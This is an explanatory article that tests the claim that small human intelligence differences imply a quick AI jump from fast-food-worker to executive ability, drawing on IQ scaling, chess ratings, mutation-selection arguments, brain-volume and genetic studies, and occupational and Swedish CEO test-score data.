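# The range of human ability, and whether small differences in intelligence explain large differences in economic roles

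## The claim and the three ways of measuring the gap

The range of human ability is the span from weak to best human performance on a given task or test. Psychologists study it to compare people, and economists study it to explain why people earn such different amounts. It also matters to forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), because a forecaster who predicts when machines will match an ordinary worker still has to estimate how much later they will match the best. According to one common argument, the delay will be very short, because a fast-food worker and a top executive differ only slightly in intelligence, so a machine that can do the first job can almost do the second.

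Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Human minds lie close together on any scale wide enough to include animals and machines.
2. The fast-food worker and the executive both lie inside that narrow band.
3. So a small difference in intelligence produces their different roles.
4. So a machine that reaches the fast-food worker's role is nearly at the executive's.

Each step contains a word for a short distance ("close", "narrow", "small", "nearly"). The four distances need not be the same, but readers naturally assume they are, which makes the steps read smoothly. Two people can have brains of similar design, score somewhat differently on a test and differ enormously in what they produce at work. None of these differences establishes how much engineering separates a machine at one person's level from a machine at the other's.

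### Where the idea comes from

The picture behind step 1 comes from *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI. In everyday life, he wrote, the scale of intelligence looks like a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. His own line, which has no units, starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, then has the village idiot and Einstein almost touching. All four are near the left end, and the long empty stretch to the right is for minds more intelligent than any we know. He argued from anatomy that the two men are close, since both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein had perhaps some "engine tweaks". He considered the "brain-design-distance" between a village idiot and a chimpanzee far greater.

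The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed with the diagram when he saw it at the 2006 Singularity Summit, and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky also passes on Carl Shulman's observation that some academics seem to space the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot, the average human and the college professor evenly along the line, with Einstein beyond even the "transhuman". He objected that both versions left no room at the top, because he thought the right-hand end belonged to things like a planet-sized computer. The post is mostly about how much space lies above humans, and it contains no estimate of how long a machine would take to get from one human's level to another's.

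A reader posting as bob unwin9 replied with a list of what Einstein and the village idiot have in common, which is a better argument for closeness than the anatomy. Both learned the grammar of their native language as children without lessons, can work out what other people want and believe, and have a working sense of how solid objects behave. Much of a fast-food job consists of using these abilities to follow a spoken order, notice that a customer is annoyed, or pick up a cup without crushing it. This is the most persuasive form of the argument, and it depends on the shared abilities being the hard part to build. If they are, a machine that has them already has most of what the executive has.

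The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, writes that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond humans in virtually every area. Bostrom went further in a 2015 TED talk, quoted in *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which he advised. He imagined AI taking many years of hard work to reach a mouse's level, many more to reach a chimpanzee's, and more again to reach the village idiot's. "And, a few moments later," he said, "we are beyond Ed Witten," a celebrated physicist.

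The book compares the gaps by size, while the talk compares them by the time needed to cross them. Engineers could take fifty years to cross the gap between the village idiot and Einstein even if it is much smaller than the gap above Einstein.

The same reasoning extends easily from physicists to jobs. *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the pace of AI progress, outlines the view that a machine will not spend years "employable but cognitively limited, or proficient but not promotion material", and then rejects the reasoning behind it. A 2023 post on a personal blog, *technological unemployment*, accepts a similar view. It claims that a lawyer, a construction worker and an engineer do work that is "not very computationally distinct", and that their jobs look different only because people are "zoomed in" on the kinds of computation that a human can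 get paid for. It therefore predicts that machines will take all or almost all jobs at about the same time. The version with a fast-food worker and an executive is a common form of the same argument, not any one writer's thesis.

### What an IQ score measures

When people say that two workers differ slightly in intelligence, the number they usually have in mind is IQ. It is the best-known score for cognitive ability, which is what intelligence tests measure in people. A test-maker gives a set of problems (vocabulary, arithmetic, number series, shape puzzles) to a large sample of people, puts their raw scores in order, and converts each person's place in the order into points. The conversion is

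IQ = 100 + 15*z*

where *z* is the person's distance from the average in standard deviations, read off a bell curve. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit of spread, and on the IQ scale one SD is 15 points by convention. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, about 95 per cent between 70 and 130, and roughly one in 44 above 130.

One score can summarize performance on many kinds of problems because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The British psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a common component, the general factor or *g*. In the simplest version of his model, a person's score on a test is their *g* multiplied by the test's weight, plus a part specific to that test. If two tests share only *g*, the correlation between them is the product of their weights, so tests with weights of 0.8 and 0.7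 should correlate at 0.56.

*g* and IQ scores describe only differences between people. An ability that everybody has to the same degree adds nothing to *g*, and test-makers leave out questions that every adult gets right because they don't help rank adults. Most of the abilities on bob unwin9's list are missing from IQ tests for that reason. IQ points therefore cannot measure the distance from a person to a chimpanzee, so they cannot show that the distance between two people is small by comparison.

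Nor can they show that the distance is small in any absolute sense, because an IQ score is a rank in the form of points. Someone with an IQ of 130 does not have 30 per cent more intelligence than someone with 100. The figure of 100 is a convention, and some American college-entrance tests used an average of 500 and an SD of 100 instead. On that scale the same two people score 700 and 500, and the "30 per cent" has become 40 per cent although nothing about either of them has changed. (The word "quotient" comes from an older method for children, which divided mental age by actual age. That was a ratio of a sort, but it made little sense for adults and test-makers gave it up.)

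The same conversion can be applied to things that have a natural unit, such as height and income. Suppose a statistician invented a height quotient and an income quotient, both with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, and assigned the points by rank. A man with a height quotient of 130 would be about 8 per cent taller than the average man, while a man with an income quotient of 130 would earn several times the median. Both men outrank about 98 per cent of other men, but the score alone doesn't show how large the underlying gap is. Intelligence might be like height in this respect, or like income, so an IQ test alone can't show whether a gap of 30 points is small or large.

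### Test score, output and development distance

The gap between the fast-food worker and the executive can be measured in three ways. The first is the gap in test scores, in IQ points or standard deviations. The second is the gap in output, which is what each of them produces. The third is the development distance, meaning the time, computing power and research needed to move a machine from one level of performance to the other.

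Unlike test scores, output can often be measured in units that allow ratios. A cook who makes 60 burgers an hour makes twice as many as one who makes 30. But output also depends on where a person works. A decision that raises profit by one per cent is worth $10,000 at a company that earns $1 million a year and $100 million at one that earns $10 billion, though the people who made it may be equally clever.

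Development distance belongs to machines and their builders. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* keeps it apart from performance and concedes that neither has a proper unit: no general measure of performance is meaningful across the whole space of possible minds, and the page compares development effort only loosely, by setting the human range beside distances such as the one from a mouse to a human. Bostrom's book has a formula for the relation between the two, which Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to one chapter, summarises as

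rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The time a machine takes to cross a stretch of the scale is the length of the stretch times its recalcitrance, divided by the effort. Suppose the stretch from chimpanzee to village idiot is 30 units long and the stretch from village idiot to Einstein is one unit. If that last unit is sixty times as hard to gain as each of the others, the short stretch takes twice as long as the long one at constant effort.

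The picture of two dots almost touching implies a quick crossing only if recalcitrance stays low between the dots. Bostrom did argue that recalcitrance would probably hold steady or fall once machines reached human level, and that effort would rise. Grace laid out his reasoning as a chain of ten statements and said she did not think it held. In the relevant pages of the book, Bostrom suggests that people may fail to notice progress among systems that all look stupid to them. A commenter on Grace's guide argued that this would explain how observers could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but gives no reason to think that recalcitrance is low.

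Chess shows how the three measures come apart, because it has a score that people and machines share. The Elo rating system gives each player a number such that the difference *D* between two players predicts the stronger one's share of the points when they meet:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

AI Impacts puts the human range of chess ratings at about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for the world champion. A grandmaster rated 2700 and a champion rated 2800 are a twentieth of that range apart. The Elo formula predicts that the champion will take 64 per cent of the points between them, which makes the champion nearly certain to win a 100-game match. Only one player can hold the world title, so if output is measured in titles, the gap between them is close to total.

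The development distance is different again, and in chess the human players' ratings don't predict it. According to AI Impacts, chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. That is an average of under 40 points a year, so at that rate the last 100 points took the whole field about two and a half years. The chart behind this estimate dates from before 1993 and its final stretch was a projection, though AI Impacts judges it about right. The distance also depends on what the builders already know. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero went from random moves to well above any human within a day of training, using methods and chips that had taken decades to develop.

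### Where the argument changes measure

Step 1, that human minds lie close together, needs a scale that includes animals and machines. Test scores cannot supply one, and Yudkowsky instead cited the shared design of human brains as evidence. His conclusion about machines follows only if similarity of design can stand in for development distance, and whether it can is a theoretical question. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address a related worry in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reply that if one sibling is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand, it is silly to insist that the two are equal. That is a fair answer to someone who doubts that "smarter" means anything across different kinds of mind, but it only ranks minds, and the fast-food argument depends on the distances between them.

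Step 2 places both workers inside the band, which adds only that they are human. The band is still narrow in whatever sense it was in step 1.

The measure first changes, without notice, with the claim that a small difference in intelligence produces the two roles. "Small" still means small compared with the distance between humans and chimpanzees, but only a difference among people could sort them into jobs. Test scores measure that difference, and executives and low-paid workers may turn out to score close together or far apart. The claim also depends on the output measure, since the roles differ in what their holders produce and earn. Finally, the claim is causal, and the first two steps do not rule out schooling, persistence, family or luck as what separates the two careers. If one of these explains much of the difference, a machine that matches the executive's intelligence may still lack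 part of what the job requires.

Step 4 then moves from people to engineering. "Nearly" has to mean that little development work remains, but the claim before it is about why two humans hold different jobs. That claim is also in some tension with the conclusion. If a small difference in intelligence is enough to keep one person at the counter and put another in charge of the company, then small differences matter a great deal, and a machine slightly below the executive's level could be stuck at the counter too. The conclusion therefore requires evidence that builders can close the remaining difference quickly.

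The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online primer, openly switches from one measure to another. It starts from an IQ-style scale, calls it ridiculous from an evolutionary point of view, and redraws it so that Einstein scores 100, an average person 98, the village idiot 90, chimpanzees 60 and rats 30. The numbers still look like IQ points, but they now stand for something like how much evolution it took to produce each brain, and they don't follow that measure consistently. The primer allows about fifty million years from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and about five million from chimpanzees to humans. If fifty million years is worth 30 points, five million should be worth three, but the new scale puts humans at least 30 points above chimpanzees. The figures are illustrations, and nobody could use them to work out how long a machine would take to get from 90 to 100.

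The evidence for that has to come from machines. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasted the "common-sense force" of Yudkowsky's argument with Katja Grace's evidence that computers in many fields took decades to go from mediocre human play to the best, and asked how both could be right. Yudkowsky said in 2025 that he had misjudged how long machines would take to cross that range.

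## Theory: whether similar brains mean a narrow range of ability

Yudkowsky argued from anatomy that the fast-food worker and the executive have similar brains. This is the best theoretical reason to expect that an AI as able as the first would need little further development to match the second. Genetics and evolution strengthen the argument. Any two people share roughly 999 of every thousand letters of DNA. Evolution took millions of years to turn an ape's brain into one that can learn grammar and algebra, and nothing on that scale separates one living person from another. A neurologist could in principle rank all humans by ability without finding a visible jump between one person and the next. So an engineer who has built a mind at the low end of the range should need only minor adjustments to reach the high end.

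### Better copies of one design

Katja Grace's AI Impacts essay lays out this argument and then rejects it. Grace agrees that human brains are very similar in design, but points out that two objects with the same design can work very differently. The most able people may simply have brains in which less has gone wrong.

Grace's example is a yard full of rocket cars. They look alike, but some do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. Their owner is also building a car from scratch, and it is still slower than any of them. The owner reasons that because the cars in the yard are so alike, the homemade one will soon be going hundreds of miles an hour once it reaches two. But suppose the slow cars are rocket cars with broken fuel tanks. Nearly all the design work in a broken rocket car is already done, so a mechanic can fix it in an afternoon. The homemade car has no rocket in it,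 and Grace estimates that the same improvement would take something like two centuries. The likeness between two cars is good evidence of how much work a mechanic who has both would need to turn one into the other, but almost no evidence of how much work an inventor who has neither would need to make the same improvement.

Grace gives the extreme example of a dead brain, which can look very much like a living one. Machines became more capable than dead humans long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that they were about to surpass living ones. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace replied that this was her point, since brains can match in visible structure and still differ in important ways.

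### Harmful mutations and selection

A species will always contain faulty copies, because every child has some mutations that neither parent had. A few of them do harm, and selection removes the harmful ones only gradually. Suppose that each person acquires on average *U* new mutations that harm the brain, and that each harmful mutation reduces its carrier's expected number of children by a fraction *s*. The number per person then settles at the level where selection removes old mutations as fast as new ones arrive:

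average number of harmful mutations per person = *U* / *s*

Some people inherit more of them than others. If the mutations are independent, the SD of the number is the square root of the average, and if each mutation costs *a* points of ability, then

SD of ability = *a* × √(*U* / *s*)

If each person has one new harmful mutation, and each mutation carried reduces reproduction by 1 per cent and ability by 1.5 points, the average person carries 100 mutations and the SD of ability is 15 points. Someone two SDs above average in ability carries about 80 mutations, and someone two SDs below carries about 120. These values are arbitrary, but the spread is as wide as on a real IQ scale, even though nobody in this imaginary population has a better design than anybody else.

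Grace's argument depends on the fact that the formula has no term for how hard it would be to improve the design. A species would show this kind of spread whether its brain was easy or nearly impossible to improve. The one exception she allows is that the spread would be informative if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain. But breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse no matter how long the machine took to design.

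She concludes that the similarity of human brains does not imply that "designing a genius is about as easy as designing an idiot", but she does not conclude that designing a genius is hard. AI Impacts applies the same caution in both directions on its page about the human range. People would probably vary a good deal whatever the facts about intelligence, so their variation supports few inferences about machines. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first, and human variation is about equally likely under both. Knowing more about why people differ could change that. For instance, if brains were improving quickly through new architecture, that would suggest that good architecture is not hard to find.

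*The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace 2015) also allows that a more nuanced version of the argument might succeed where the simple one fails. A reader of Grace's earlier essay had suggested such a version, guessing that selection for intelligence was probably never very strong between the first mammals and the first humans, so human brains can't work very differently from ordinary mammalian ones. Grace conceded that on this assumption the distance from the best chimpanzee to the best human should also be roughly small, because improvements in design would account for it. She did not know whether the assumption was true, and wondered why intelligence would vary so smoothly across animals if it was useful only near the human level. The reader's argument is better than the simple one because it concerns differences in design rather than differences between copies of the same design.

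### Why machines might still cross slowly

Grace's reply removes a reason to expect machines to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't explain why they would cross it slowly, as they did in chess and Go. Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, usually likes explanations that appeal to mutations, but he thought this one didn't address the main puzzle. The difference between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him immeasurably greater than that between an average person and Einstein.

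One of his own suggestions is that bad chess players use the wrong mental hardware. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks in the game, and it manages a couple of operations a second. Human brains may be in a similar position. They do fast, complicated computation whenever someone catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. On this view, a bad chess player is using something like the block calculator, while a master, who may report simply seeing patterns on the board, is using some of the brain's more powerful hardware.

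The worst human players may then be close to the worst play possible, and mice aren't on the scale. A machine that starts at the bottom of such a scale has to make nearly all its progress within the human range. One participant in the online debate *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* suspects that this holds more widely, with differences between people looking much bigger in tasks only humans do, such as writing fiction or programming, than in tasks other animals also do, such as finding a way through a maze.

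If so, the fast-food argument may be wrong about which of the two jobs is harder. The brain is specialized for the everyday abilities that fast-food work requires, while reading a balance sheet is more like playing chess. The first kind of task need not be easier for a machine just because it is easier for people.

Alexander raised driving as an objection to his own idea, since it should suit the evolved brain as well as any modern task does. In 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. But he also thought the cars had far better reflexes than people and coped far worse with ice or an animal in the road. Their place among human drivers may therefore have been an average of very unequal skills, which would be weak evidence of how widely people vary at any one skill.

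He considered the explanation that machines may seem to linger at human level because they are superhuman at some parts of a task and hopeless at others. He was still surprised by how often the average fell within the human range. A comment by alexsloat on a related puzzle largely explains this. People arrange contests between humans and computers only where both sides have a chance, so nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets. With that addition the explanation still holds, though it accounts better for the comparisons people choose to make than for the decades that chess programs needed.

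Alexander's last explanation was that humans may be so far beyond other animals that even the variation among them is enormous. He found this shocking and thought it fitted the data very well. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If builders take five years to reach the chimpanzee and keep gaining four points a year, they reach the village idiot seven and a half years later and Einstein thirty-seven and a half years after that. But he chose the scores to produce this result, and the one real measure he tried gives no clear answer. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what its body size would predict, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The difference between chimpanzees and humans is larger than that between mice and chimpanzees,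 but the ratio is smaller.

### Brain volume

Alexander also compared brain sizes among humans. In a sample of 46 men, volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That spread of 450 is a little less than the difference of about 550 between the smallest of those brains and a large chimpanzee's. As a very rough guess, then, Einstein might be as far from the village idiot as the village idiot is from a chimpanzee.

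Brain volume, however, is a poor stand-in for cognitive ability. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 independent samples, with more than 26,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Reasonable alternative ways of choosing and combining the studies mostly gave values in the mid-0.20s, with extremes of 0.10 and 0.37. An early scanning study had reported 0.51, but later ones generally found less. *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* (Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar, newer figure of 0.275 for total brain volume and general cognitive function, from 18,363 people. Its own maps of 38,379 adults show weaker associations at individual points on the brain's surface, none above 0.17.

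A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in IQ scores. Someone whose brain is one SD larger than average has an expected IQ of 103.6. Guessing that everyone's IQ is 100 gives errors with an SD of 15 points, and knowing each person's brain volume reduces that only to 14.6. Factors other than brain size therefore account for most of the difference between high and low scorers, so the range of human brain volumes can't serve as a range of ability. Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, likewise warned against treating brain size as a direct proxy for differences in human intelligence.

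The correlation also doesn't settle how much a machine would gain from being bigger, because the largest brain in Alexander's sample is less than one and a half times the size of the smallest, while an engineer can make a computer model a hundred times larger than the last one.

### Genes

Genetic studies can test the mutation argument more directly. Van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, searched the DNA of 490,700 people, most of them from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They found 620 independent common variants associated with test scores. Such variants typically shift a score by less than 0.1 SD, or 1.5 IQ points. They also found 26 genes in which rare damaging variants lowered scores, usually by between a quarter of an SD and a full SD, and none in which such variants raised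 them. We would expect damaging mutations to produce this pattern. For many participants, though, the researchers had to estimate the test score from other information, and in a check such estimates correlated only 0.46 with real scores.

*A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* (Spain, Pedroso and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,409 people, whose estimated IQ averaged 176, with 3,253 others. The study found fewer rare variants associated with very high intelligence than expected by chance, which fits the idea that rare variants more often do harm than good. It did not confirm any single variant as a cause of very high intelligence.

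But rare damage of this kind explains little of the ordinary spread of ability. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, cite an estimate that rare variants in protein-coding DNA account for about 1 per cent of the variance in adult cognitive performance. In their own data on 6,495 British children, the effect of damaging variants at age four was 3.9 times as large among the lowest scorers as among the highest. By sixteen they could no longer detect a difference. An earlier study, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, found no association in 1,596 Scots. It counted all the rare variants equally, while Malawsky and colleagues gave more weight to genes in which selection acts strongly against damage.

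The broken fuel tank analogy therefore fits some severe disabilities but fits the fast-food worker poorly. Spain and colleagues cite Swedish research on 360,000 pairs of siblings and 9,000 pairs of twins, which found that very high intelligence runs in families as much as ordinary intelligence does, while severe intellectual disability does not. Within the normal range, the genetic part of the difference in intelligence between two people seems to come more from thousands of genetic variants with small effects than from a few that cause serious damage.

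Those settings may allow a wide range of ability. Suppose ability depended on 10,000 equally important settings, each independently having an even chance of being favourable. The average person would have 5,000 favourable settings, and the SD would be 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 SDs above average, with no change to the basic design. Alexander reports that the physicist Stephen Hsu has calculated a similar figure for the limit of genetic engineering. Both calculations assume that small effects keep adding up far beyond the ability of any human who has ever lived, which nobody has tested.

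If this were true, a good design could get much better without redesign, which would support the case that machines will cross the human range quickly. But geneticists find favourable settings by comparing hundreds of thousands of working brains, and someone building a machine has no such population to copy from. Neither the size of a genetic effect nor the number of variants converts into years of research or computing power.

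### When the argument would apply to a machine

Only a conditional claim remains of the argument from similarity. If someone already has a good design and a weak copy of it, they may be able to produce a strong copy easily. The brains of fast-food workers and executives are copies of the same design, but a machine that can just about do fast-food work may be the best its builders can make. Grace told a reader that, with so much effort going into AI, it would be strange for anyone to have a good design and only broken copies of it.

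She may have dismissed the possibility too quickly. A design can be sound but small, and builders have since improved language models a great deal by training similar designs with more data and computing power. Alexander compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge. In that case, turning a weak machine into a strong one could take little research but much more computing power, and the human brain can't tell us how much of either is needed.

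The comparison with humans is relevant if the machine works enough like a person for the same kinds of adjustment to help, and the easiest evidence to check is its mistakes. Chess programs made different mistakes from weak human players. Early programs searched enormous numbers of moves and replies, while good human players ignore most moves at a glance. A position offers about thirty legal moves, so a program that examined all of them needed about thirty times the computing power to look one move further ahead. If computing power doubled every two years, that took roughly ten years. Real programs skipped many lines and did better, but cnq7, a commenter on Alexander's post, thought that this kind of search explained much of their slow, steady improvement. Another commenter, Kurt Dietrich, noted in 2017 that the best engines still misjudged some endgames that people could solve, although by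 then they could beat the world champion.

The same check would work for a machine at a counter or in an office. Suppose a person and a machine each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The person misses the 40 hardest, as weaker test-takers tend to do, while the machine misses 40 that include some of the easiest. If the machine had missed the same questions as the person, its builders would have some reason to hope that whatever separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones would also raise the machine's score. Because its errors are scattered, they have to find the cause of each kind of failure, and they can't estimate how long that will take from the similarity of human brains.

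## Test scores from low-paid work to the executive suite

The third step of the fast-food argument is that a small difference in intelligence puts one person behind a counter and another in charge of a company. Survey researchers and armies have tested huge numbers of people and recorded their jobs, so the difference can be measured in IQ points rather than inferred from brains or genes.

### Average scores by occupation

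*(Not just) Intelligence stratifies the occupational hierarchy* (Wolfram, 2023) ranks British occupations by test score, using data from Understanding Society, a survey of more than 40,000 households. Between 2011 and 2013, interviewers gave five short tests to people aged 16 and over. People recalled lists of words, continued number series, solved everyday arithmetic problems, did repeated subtractions in their heads and named as many animals as they could in a minute. Wolfram excluded vets because they did too well at naming animals. He extracted a general factor from the five scores, adjusted it for age and put it on the IQ scale. He had both a score and an occupation for 29,036 people.

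Of the 360 occupations he ranked, physical scientists had the highest average, about 114, and packers, bottlers, canners and fillers had the lowest, about 87. The 27-point difference is nearly two SDs, which isn't small for an IQ test.

In the supplementary table to Wolfram's paper, managing directors and chief executives average 108.3, slightly below primary school teachers (109.4) and slightly above police officers (107.7). The category is broad, so the figure doesn't describe the heads of the largest companies in particular. These executives stood out more in their self-ratings. Their confidence that they could cope with difficulties was 0.45 SD above average and their willingness to take risks was 0.39 SD above, compared with 0.27 and 0.12 for physicists.

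Packers rank lowest, so no kitchen or catering job can average less than about 87. The gap between kitchen staff and chief executives is therefore at most about 21 points, and probably smaller, since few occupations can be right at the bottom. *What is the average IQ by profession?*, a summary of mostly American data by Warne, the chief scientist of a testing company, puts the least demanding jobs in the low 90s. If kitchen staff average 92, they are 16 points below the executives.

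Many occupations had very few people in the survey. For a tenth of them Wolfram had no more than eight or nine respondents, and an average of nine scores can easily be off by several points. He therefore mixed each occupation's observed average with a prediction:

estimate = *γ* × observed average + (1 − *γ*) × predicted average

The prediction comes from O*NET, an American database in which experts rate the abilities, skills and knowledge that each job calls for. The weight *γ* depends on how noisy the observed average is:

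*γ* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *ψ*)

Here *ψ* is the sampling variance of the observed average, and *σ*² is the variance among occupations that the experts' ratings can't predict. Suppose *σ*² is 10. If an occupation has nine respondents and their scores have an SD of 13, *ψ* is about 19 and the observed average gets a weight of only 0.35. With 400 respondents, the weight is 0.96.

This makes the estimates much steadier, but for a rare occupation the estimate depends mainly on how demanding experts think the job is. The ranking therefore partly assumes that demanding jobs have able people in them. The problem is limited, because the experts' ratings account for about 80 per cent of the variance in the occupational averages and the two sets of estimates agree closely. Still, the averages for common jobs are more reliable than those for rare ones.

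### How much the occupations overlap

An average difference of 27 points doesn't mean that every scientist outscores every packer. Wolfram found that differences between occupations account for 24.1 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability. The other three quarters lies among people who do the same job. The SD within a typical occupation is therefore

15 × √(1 − 0.241) ≈ 13.1 points

which is only two points less than the SD of the whole population. If someone picks one scientist and one packer at random, the difference between their scores has an SD of 13.1 × √2, or about 18.5 points. The scientist leads by 27 points on average, which is 1.46 of these SDs, so on a bell curve the packer comes out ahead about 7 per cent of the time.

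By the same calculation, a kitchen worker has a 12 per cent chance of outscoring a chief executive if kitchen staff average 87, and a 19 per cent chance if they average 92.

These figures are rough because Wolfram's 24.1 per cent corrects for measurement error, while his IQ scale includes it. Actual test scores would overlap a little more, with the packer scoring higher about 8 per cent of the time. If the tests measured ability without error, that figure would be closer to 4 per cent.

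High-scoring occupations also tend to have a narrower spread of scores. A common explanation is that demanding jobs exclude people below some threshold, while people of every level take undemanding ones, including students and others who don't plan to stay. The tendency is weak, with a correlation of −0.28 between an occupation's average score and its spread, and it hardly affects the overlap between occupations. If scientists had an SD of 11 and packers an SD of 14, a packer would still outscore a scientist in 6 to 7 per cent of random pairings.

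Researchers have disagreed for decades about how closely people's jobs are related to their ability. Wolfram lists estimates of the share of variance in test scores that lies between occupations, which range from 51 per cent, among white American soldiers in the Second World War, to 18 per cent. The sociologist Robert Hauser produced some of the lowest estimates, using a study of 10,317 people who graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957. Occupation accounted for 22 per cent of the variance for their first jobs, 20 per cent for their jobs in the mid-1970s and 19 per cent for those in the early 1990s. Wolfram objects that a sample of graduates excludes high-school dropouts, many of whom have low scores, and so makes occupations look more alike. Even so, the median scores for occupations in the Wisconsin study ranged from 92.4 to 118.7, according to Warne, a gap very close to the British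 gap.

Hauser's declining figures fit poorly with the theory that people gradually move towards jobs that match their abilities. If they did, the match between ability and occupation should become closer as careers go on. Wolfram's own data fit the theory better. Occupation accounted for 30 per cent of the variance in the older half of his sample and 24 per cent in the younger half, but this compares different generations rather than following the same people through their careers.

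The dispute makes only a modest difference to the overlap. With the gap held at 27 points, the packer outscores the scientist 8 per cent of the time using Hauser's lowest figure, and between 3 and 4 per cent using the wartime one. On any of these estimates, the averages are far apart, but a good many packers still outscore some scientists.

Hauser also concluded that test scores affect occupational success mostly through schooling. People with high scores stay in education longer, which gets them better jobs. Among people with the same schooling, a higher score makes much less difference. If he is right, the executive's higher score helped them get years of training that the fast-food worker may lack.

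### Swedish executives tested at eighteen

Household surveys include very few heads of large companies. Sweden has much better data on them, because for decades its armed forces tested almost every man at about age 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer linked the test results of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 to their later jobs and incomes. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

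The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. The armed forces reported the result on a nine-step stanine scale, whose middle steps are each half an SD wide. A psychologist then interviewed each man and scored his noncognitive ability, meaning traits such as persistence, emotional stability, initiative and readiness to take responsibility. Men got no extra credit for wanting to be soldiers, so the interview score is useful outside the army too. The researchers also had each man's height.

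The averages below come from Adams and colleagues and are converted from the nine-step scale. A "large" company here has assets of more than 10 billion kronor, about $1.3 billion.

| Group | Men | Cognitive ability (IQ scale) | Noncognitive ability (SDs above average) | Yearly income (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men tested | 1,268,176 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| CEOs, assets under 100 million | 21,937 | 107 | 0.6 | 752 |
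| CEOs, 100 million to 1 billion | 3,266 | 111 | 0.9 | 1,773 |
| CEOs, 1 to 10 billion | 672 | 113 | 1.1 | 3,402 |
| CEOs, over 10 billion | 148 | 116 | 1.3 | 6,219 |
| Physicians | 9,384 | 118 | 0.7 | 834 |
| Engineers | 39,567 | 115 | 0.5 | 572 |
| Lawyers | 6,192 | 112 | 0.6 | 761 |
| Finance professionals | 8,823 | 109 | 0.6 | 1,071 |

The heads of the largest companies scored about as well as engineers and slightly worse than physicians. They earned more than seven times as much as physicians. They were further ahead of other professionals in the interview than in the written test, and were more than four centimetres taller than the average man.

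In the Swedish data, the median large-company CEO was in the top 17 per cent of men in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. Earlier estimates were higher. One, based on the colleges that American CEOs attended, put 39 per cent of those at Fortune 500 companies in the top 1 per cent. Only 17 per cent of the Swedish large-company CEOs were in the top 4 per cent. The American companies are bigger on average, which may explain part of the difference, but the college someone attended is also a much less direct measure of ability than a test.

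The large-company group has only 148 men, so each one noticeably affects the percentages. Twelve of them had scored on the middle step or the step just below it, and none had scored on the bottom three steps, which held a fifth of all conscripts. Twenty-five had reached the top step. A conscript on the top step was about twelve times as likely as one on the middle step to end up running a large company, but only about one in 2,100 of the roughly 53,000 top scorers did so.

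A randomly chosen Swedish man would outscore a randomly chosen large-company CEO about 14 per cent of the time and tie with him on the nine-step scale another 12 per cent. The study doesn't give separate scores for kitchen workers, who would presumably do somewhat less well than the average man.

### Several traits together, and pay

Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a CEO, and used the results as weights for a combined score. Noncognitive ability received 58 per cent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. By their reckoning an extra centimetre of height was worth about as much as 0.9 IQ points. (Height may of course stand for other things, such as health in childhood or the impression a man makes at an interview.)

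The median large-company CEO was in the top 5 per cent on the combined score but in the top 0.1 per cent for income. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than he did. Of the roughly 54,000 whose occupations the researchers knew, around 18,000 were managers in companies, over 100 for each large-company CEO, and 3,610 of those managers ran smaller firms. So a preference for becoming doctors or professors can't fully explain why so few men with these traits ran large companies.

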